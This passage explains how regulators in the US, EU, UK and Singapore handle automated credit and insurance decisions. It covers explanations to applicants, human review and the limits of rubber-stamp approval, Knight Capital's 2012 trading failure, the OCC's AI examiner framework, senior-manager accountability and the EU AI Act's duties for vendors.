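US lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply state that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that lenders could not use the complexity of their algorithms to excuse a vague notice.

The official commentary on Regulation B addresses both problems in the Shapley example. It requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the scoring system actually used, so a lender may not cite balances if its model ignores them. For the baseline, it accepts a comparison either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Two lenders with the same model could therefore lawfully give the same person different main reasons. The notice does not have to explain how a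 factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can make such decisions in certain cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, but must then generally let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

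In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". SCHUFA, the German agency in the case, had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. Under that argument, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have decided anything. The ruling also means that the law still applies when a bank employee routinely follows the score.

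In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

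The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the two-input example, the lender could write that the predicted risk would have been 12% with low card balances, and that the loan would have been approved. This explanation is more useful to the applicant than the 6-point Shapley value. It also tells people how to improve their scores without necessarily becoming safer borrowers, so lenders have some reason to disclose only changes that affect ability to repay.

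### When loan officers override a model

Human discretion improved lending in one randomised experiment and performed worse than automation in another. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a US company that supplied credit models to firms selling goods on credit. Some of these firms, chosen at random, got a slider for adjusting the model's assessments, and their adjustments improved the assessments on average. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a car lender that randomly assigned applications to a person or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans were about 10% more profitable and defaulted less often.

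In the first experiment, people could add what they knew about a customer to the model's output, whereas the second compared people with an algorithm. Reviewers' incentives also matter. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) examined more than 240,000 applications at a European bank that paid loan officers partly by volume. When an applicant's first score fell just short of the bank's strict cut-off, officers were more likely to change the inputs and try again. Loans that took more attempts to pass defaulted more often.

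A bank should log each override and the reason for it. ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, recommends keeping such logs. The bank should also compare the outcomes with the model's predictions, but it can do this only for applicants whom staff approved against the model's recommendation. If an officer rejects someone the model would have accepted, the bank can't tell whether the officer was right, because it never observes whether that applicant would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem.

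### When reviewers defer to a model

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked. They did not defer completely, because when the AI was always wrong they had to overrule it to answer correctly.

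Some of the physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which is often proposed as a way to reduce deference to the AI. In the final stage they did worse than the others (52% against 65%). The study was a laboratory test of one skill, and 38% of participants were still in training. Neely still expects credit officers to do no better.

Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child-welfare hotline where a fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Besides the score, they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history. A loan officer who sees only the score and the data behind it is less likely to notice an error.

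Approval can also become a habit. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, relays figures that the AI company Anthropic published about its coding agent. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of habit, because most commands may have been harmless. Anthropic was also announcing that automatic approval would become the default, so the comparison supported its product decision. The gap in detection rates is still too large to ignore, though an underwriter's position differs from that of a programmer approving commands.

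Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI also erodes the skills reviewers need. They want developers to design agents around the needs of the people who oversee them. The paper is a position paper that draws on earlier research into automation, so it does not measure how quickly an underwriter's judgement would decline.

### Approving each action or watching the system

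With a human in the loop, somebody approves each action before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while somebody monitors it and can step in. In a hypothetical example, a bank's agent makes 3,000 payments in a seven-hour day. Checking one properly takes two minutes, so checking them all would take 100 hours. A team of three would have about 25 seconds for each payment.

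If one payment in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, so the approval records will look excellent even though the reviewer catches no errors. The bank could test its reviewers by adding known errors to the queue and blocking those payments from leaving. If a reviewer catches 10 of 40 planted errors, the bank can estimate that the review stops about a quarter of such mistakes.

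Monitoring needs fewer people but lets some errors through. The agent makes about seven payments a minute, so if the person watching takes five minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, about 36 payments will already have gone out.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software contained no machine learning, but the case shows how little monitoring achieves when software trades at high speed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a 2013 order.

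Knight had updated the program that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers it ran on. The update reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the new code, the setting switched that function back on. After Knight stopped using the function, another change to the program had disconnected the counter that stopped it once an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

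Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. That is too fast for a person to react, but a program could have refused further orders at the limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges under a rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

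An automatic limit also rests on an assumption, because someone has to decide in advance what is abnormal. If the bank in the payments example stops its agent after £1 million in an hour, it will block legitimate payments on a busy payday and allow a fraud of £900,000 an hour. No limit on size or speed would help with a credit model that wrongly declines people one at a time.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

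US bank supervisors have recently tried to describe adequate human review. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, warned that the risks of weak controls rise steeply as AI moves from informing people to assisting them and then acting for them. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, announced a framework that helps examiners assess banks' use of AI. The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" as a label for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and coding assistants as well as more advanced systems.

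The framework has six pillars, which the OCC explains roughly as follows:

- Purpose: what the system may do.
- Risk: what happens if its output or action is unfit for that purpose.
- Control: what prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience: whether the bank can contain a failure, recover from it and put it right.
- Assurance: what evidence there is that the controls still work.

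Controls can become stricter as the possible consequences grow, even when the technology is simple. The OCC says, for example, that a basic rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for rating a system: the consequences of its decisions, whether the bank can reverse them, their impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) points out that explainability includes whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for an adverse-action notice, the letter that explains a refusal of credit.

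Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four illustrative tiers:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly, with at least some autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
| 2. High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
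| 3. Moderate | Supports decisions; a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4. Low | No direct action; no customer or financial data | General staff questions, ordinary coding help |

Human review has to be more than "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists what a reviewer may need to reject, change or halt an action: expertise, information, capacity and authority. High-volume approvals can undermine oversight, as can monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene. A team with 25 seconds to review each payment would probably lack the capacity, whatever its expertise. The framework also covers controls that do not depend on a reviewer's attention, including kill switches and limits on what an agent can access and how fast it can act.

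The tiers depend on this test because mandatory approval by a person is one of the features that can place a system in the moderate tier instead of the high one. If the approval is a formality, the bank has overstated its control and may have understated the risk, which could lead to lighter testing. Examiners could ask for the results of planted-error tests instead of accepting an organisation chart that lists a reviewer.

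The framework is not binding, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring explain that departing from it is not enough for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem that a bank has to fix. Examiners would need a violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets the financial-risk criteria in force since 2 November. Although the framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, its advice on reviewers would be just as relevant to an underwriter who approves whatever a set of boosted trees recommends.

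### Doubts in the UK about human review

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which said in September that a person's mere presence does not meet that standard. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they also need permission and enough time to act on that view.

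Financial authorities have questioned how far firms can rely on human review. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more than human review. Industry members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium had voiced similar doubts in February. Some thought that human review would become harder as firms adopt agents and use them in markets, and one said that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time, rather than its outputs. Members also questioned kill switches, because switching off a faulty system could stop payments that customers depend on. A bank that installs one therefore needs a tested way to continue those payments.

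Holding a manager accountable for 3,000 payments a day gives the manager a reason to pay for enough reviewers, automatic limits, and tests that plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, although the manager still cannot check every payment personally. That reason is weaker when the losses fall on customers instead of the bank, unless the law makes the manager or the bank bear them.

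## Who is answerable for a model's decisions

A rejected applicant usually deals only with the lender, but several companies may have contributed to the decision. Financial regulators generally hold the lender responsible for the whole decision, including the parts it bought from suppliers and cannot inspect. Whether the lender can recover anything from those suppliers depends mainly on its contracts with them.

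### An update that changes who gets a loan

Suppose the invented lender stops scoring applicants itself and buys a score from a vendor. It sends the vendor each applicant's bank statements. The vendor uses a language model made by another company, the developer, to sort the entries into wages, rent and other categories, and calculates the score from the totals. One month the developer releases a new version that no longer counts payments from taxi and delivery apps as wages. Drivers and couriers now appear to have almost no income, and the lender declines 70% of them, up from 40%.

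The lender receives 800 applications a month, 40 of them from drivers and couriers. It used to refuse about 320 and now refuses about 332. The total often varies by more than that by chance, so a manager who watches only the total will not notice. Among drivers and couriers, refusals have risen from 16 to 28, while chance would usually keep them between 10 and 22. The lender could find the fault within a month if it tracked refusals by type of income. Repayment records would not reveal it, because they cover only approved applicants.

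The lender could also find the fault before the update takes effect by asking the vendor to score 1,000 past applications with both versions of the model. Because the applications are identical, any difference in the scores must come from the update. If 50 of the applicants were drivers or couriers, about 15 more of them would fail under the new version. But the lender can run this test only if it hears about the update in time and both versions are available. It has no contract with the developer, so it relies on the vendor to tell it about the update.

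| | What they should do about the update in the UK | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whatever its contract with the vendor requires | A claim by the vendor |
| Vendor | Whatever its contract with the lender requires | A claim by the lender |
| Underwriters who use the score | Report refusals that look wrong | Regulatory action for serious personal misconduct |
| Responsible senior manager | Make sure that staff test updates and monitor refusals | A personal fine or ban |
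| Board | Set limits on the use of AI and review its results | Penalties for the firm, and for directors who are senior managers |
| Lender | Find the error, correct it and put right any harm | A fine, compensation and discrimination claims |

A vendor that collects information about people's finances to supply to lenders needs FCA authorisation as a credit reference agency. The vendor in this example only scores data that the lender sends, so it probably does not need authorisation. In that case, the FCA could not fine it for the mistake.

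### Personal responsibility under UK rules

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to UK banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can penalise a manager if it proves that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

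None of the regime's roles is specifically for AI. The head of lending uses the score, the head of operations manages the vendor, and the head of risk oversees models, so each could assume another was checking updates. SS1/23 reduces this problem for banks within its scope, which should make one senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework.

David Geale, an FCA executive director, told MPs that individuals were "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers, according to The Stack. The requirement of reasonable steps limits this responsibility. If a manager negotiated advance notice of updates and set up monthly checks on refusals, but the vendor failed to give notice, the manager has a good defence provided that the checks caught the fault and the lender corrected it quickly. A manager who relied on the vendor's sales brochure does not have a good defence.

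Managers can be fined personally for failing to supervise a supplier, as a case at the bank TSB shows. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform run by a company in the same group, and many customers could not use their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. The case did not involve machine learning, and the failure was obvious within hours, whereas a lender could wrongly decline couriers for years before anyone complained.

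### The Consumer Duty and the FCA's examples

Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and monitor the results. A lender that never checked whether its software could read couriers' income would struggle to show that it had complied, although the Duty does not oblige lenders to accept any particular applicant.

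Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but a courier who is refused cannot know that a software update caused the refusal. The Duty therefore protects couriers only if the lender monitors its own decisions or the FCA asks to see the figures.

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) reports that the examples contain 20 short case studies and cover tools embedded in other systems, which would include the developer's model inside the vendor's score. The examples create no new requirements.

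National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, and one had to redesign a product after the model behind it was retired. Another firm designed its service to avoid depending on a single provider. Some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge decisions.

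The FCA also suggests that firms negotiate a contractual right to notice of model updates, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains. The lender needs this right, but it would also have to negotiate time to compare the old and new versions. A large bank may get such terms, but a small lender may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms that completed the full questionnaire in the 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. The figure does not show how many of them also ran their own tests, which can be difficult. The FCA contacted about 140 firms during 2025 and reported that these firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party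 suppliers in finance* (2026)).

The FCA does not expect senior managers to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their area. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the examples shed little light on what the FCA expects. His criticism is fair in the running case, where the lender's manager now knows that untested assurances are poor practice, but not whether scoring 1,000 old applications once a year would be a reasonable step. A fixed number would not suit every lender, though, and the FCA says it will update the examples as the technology changes.

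### Parliament's criticism and the regulators' reply

The FCA wrote the examples partly in response to Parliament. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticised regulators for doing too little about the risks of AI. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted FCA guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. The committee also called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision. HFW points out that the committee cannot impose any of these measures.

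In its reply, the Bank of England cited the market simulations described earlier. These only partly answer the call for stress tests, because they do not test whether a particular lender could cope with a faulty model. The FCA defended avoiding "traditional methods of rules and guidance" by pointing to how fast the technology was changing, but agreed to publish examples (Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*). By November the FCA had published them and the Treasury had designated its first critical suppliers.

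The authorities still see no need for separate AI rules. An FCA-commissioned review by Sheldon Mills, published in July, concluded that the existing framework remained fit for purpose, according to Mondaq's *The Mills Review*. In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that it was not asking for new powers over AI. The FCA is extending incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. If the lender caught the faulty update just before using it, that could count as a near-miss, and reporting it could help the FCA warn the vendor's other customers.

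### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

If the lender were in France, the vendor would have its own duties. The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It exempts fraud detection and does not list car or home insurance pricing as high-risk.

The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The vendor must manage risks, check its data, test the system, and give the lender instructions that explain the system's purpose and limits. It must also monitor the system after selling it. The vendor has to assess the system again if an update affects compliance and was not part of the original assessment.

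The vendor's technical documentation must state the assumptions behind its main design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for". This addresses hidden assumptions more directly than SR 26-2 does. A vendor whose model predicts default within 12 months would have to say so, and an authority could ask why lenders use the score for five-year loans. But documenting a bad target does not correct it, and the Act does not give the lender a general right to see the documentation.

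The lender must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell applicants that it is using AI. Before first using the system, the lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. If the lender has reason to think the system endangers those rights, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. A lender that sells the score under its own name, or substantially modifies the system, takes on the provider's duties as well.

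The developer has separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, including giving companies that build on it up-to-date information about what it can and cannot do. This should help the vendor, although a general description of a new version might not mention that it reads courier payments differently.

Authorities can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, and a vendor with a turnover of €20 million a fine of up to €600,000.

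The EU AI Act's duties for credit scoring and insurance pricing were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

Lenders in the EU have other duties in the meantime. Under a revised consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, people can ask for human intervention and an explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Under the EU court's SCHUFA ruling, the vendor can also be answerable under data-protection law if the lender draws strongly on the vendor's score.

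### Insurance and Singapore

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates EU insurance supervisors, issued an opinion on AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion would cover the invented home insurer whose optimiser charged loyal customers more. It explains how existing insurance law applies to fairness, data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the opinion, an insurer remains responsible for systems it buys, and if a supplier keeps the details secret, the insurer should compensate with contract terms, audits or its own tests.

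The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper in July 2025 on how supervisors worldwide can apply its existing principles to AI. The paper covers governance, robustness, transparency and fairness, and adds no new requirements.

In the US, states are the main regulators of insurance. In December 2023 the state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue to its insurers. Under the bulletin, every insurer should have a written programme for governing AI, including checks on suppliers and contracts that require suppliers to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. By 2025 about half the states and the District of Columbia had adopted it. A few states have taken their own approach, including Colorado, which has binding rules.

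The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has moved from describing good practice to drafting guidelines. Its December 2024 paper reviewed selected banks. Mondaq reports that MAS suggested rating each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. It also suggested that banks do extra testing on systems they buy and require suppliers, by contract, to tell them when they introduce AI. Under such a contract, the vendor in the example would have to tell the lender when it first adopted a language model, but might not have to report the later update.

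In November 2025, MAS consulted on guidelines for all financial institutions. The draft covers board oversight, inventories, materiality ratings and controls from development to retirement, and proposes a 12-month transition period. The table compares the draft with the other approaches.

| | Purpose | Assumptions | Testing | Supplier | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA examples | Identify the customer's need before designing the system | No specific list | Test outcomes for different groups of customers | Test assurances; plan for updates | No, but the underlying rules are |
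| EU AI Act | State the intended purpose and what the system optimises | Document those behind the data and design | Test before sale and monitor afterwards | Separate duties for provider, deployer and developer | Yes; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| EIOPA opinion | Assess the effect of each use on customers | Record the data and modelling methods | Check accuracy, robustness and fairness | Insurer stays responsible; use contracts, audits or tests | No, but it interprets binding law |
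| IAIS paper | Match supervision to the risk of the use | Make the system's results explainable | Check robustness and fairness | Insurer stays responsible | No |
| NAIC bulletin | Govern each use according to its possible harm | Check that the data suit the use | Validate, and retest for drift | Check suppliers; seek audit rights | No, but state insurance laws are |
| MAS draft | Record each use in an inventory | Check that the data are suitable and representative | Test before and during use, according to risk | Assess suppliers and make up for missing information | No, but MAS can take compliance into account |

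All six cover testing and suppliers, but only the AI Act expressly requires a document stating what the system optimises. That requirement does not cover the car or home insurance pricing in the earlier examples.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Thousands of firms may depend on the same supplier, and it would be wasteful for each firm to investigate that supplier separately. The EU and UK have therefore given financial authorities direct oversight of some suppliers.

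Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, European authorities can request information from critical technology suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. As a last resort, supervisors can make financial firms stop using a supplier that has not dealt with serious risks. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* reports that 19 suppliers had been designated under DORA by July 2026.

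The UK's rules came into force in January 2025, but the Treasury did not designate any suppliers until July 2026, when it named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA can make rules for these suppliers, investigate them, censure them publicly and restrict their services to financial firms, but have no legal power to fine them.

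Neither regime would do much about the update in the example. A small score vendor is unlikely to be important enough for designation. None of the nine companies designated by the UK is mainly a developer of AI models, although Google and Microsoft supply models through their cloud services. The Treasury Committee has said the government may eventually need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

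Even designating the developer might not help, because both regimes mainly cover resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers from failures, and the developer's service never stopped. Oversight of BlackRock's Aladdin, an investment and risk-management platform that many institutions use, has a similar gap. Supervisors can ask how Aladdin would recover from an outage, but if it underestimated a risk, its users could all make the same mistake while the platform ran normally.

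The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) says that financial firms remain responsible for checking suppliers and planning for failures, even when a supplier has been designated a critical third party.

### Existing duties or a law specific to AI

The strongest argument for relying on existing duties is that they apply whatever technology the lender uses. The Consumer Duty covers harm from a boosted model, a spreadsheet or a careless underwriter, so nobody has to decide whether the lender's scoring formula counts as AI. The duties also apply now, whereas the EU has postponed its rules for credit scoring by 16 months. And they make one firm, the lender, responsible to the customer, so it cannot shift the blame to the vendor.

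Financial firms mostly support this approach. In a letter to ministers, the Bank of England deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) reported that most participants in three industry meetings saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. These banks and insurers would have had to follow any new rules, so their view is weak evidence of whether customers are well protected.

Some firms also find the existing duties unclear. Industry representatives told MPs that the uncertainty was having a "chilling effect" on advanced uses of AI. The trade body TheCityUK told the FCA that its members wanted clarity about how the duties apply when supply chains include unregulated technology companies. Some wanted worked examples, while others were wary of new guidance without evidence of a defined problem.

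That uncertainty about suppliers points to the main weakness of the UK approach. The lender has a duty to prevent harm from the score, but the vendor and developer hold the information it needs to do so. The lender can secure that information by contract only if it has enough bargaining power. The AI Act gives each company its own duties, so even a small lender would be entitled to basic information about the score.

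The Act has weaknesses too. Its list of high-risk uses leaves out car insurance but includes credit scores for small loans. A vendor could also produce excellent documentation for a score that harms people, and the authorities would notice only by reading it critically. A narrower rule would give the lender in the example much of the same benefit. It could require credit-score vendors to give notice of material model changes and keep the old version available long enough for lenders to compare results. The UK could introduce such a rule without a general AI law, though vendors whose scores depend on another company's model would first have to secure the same terms from its developer.
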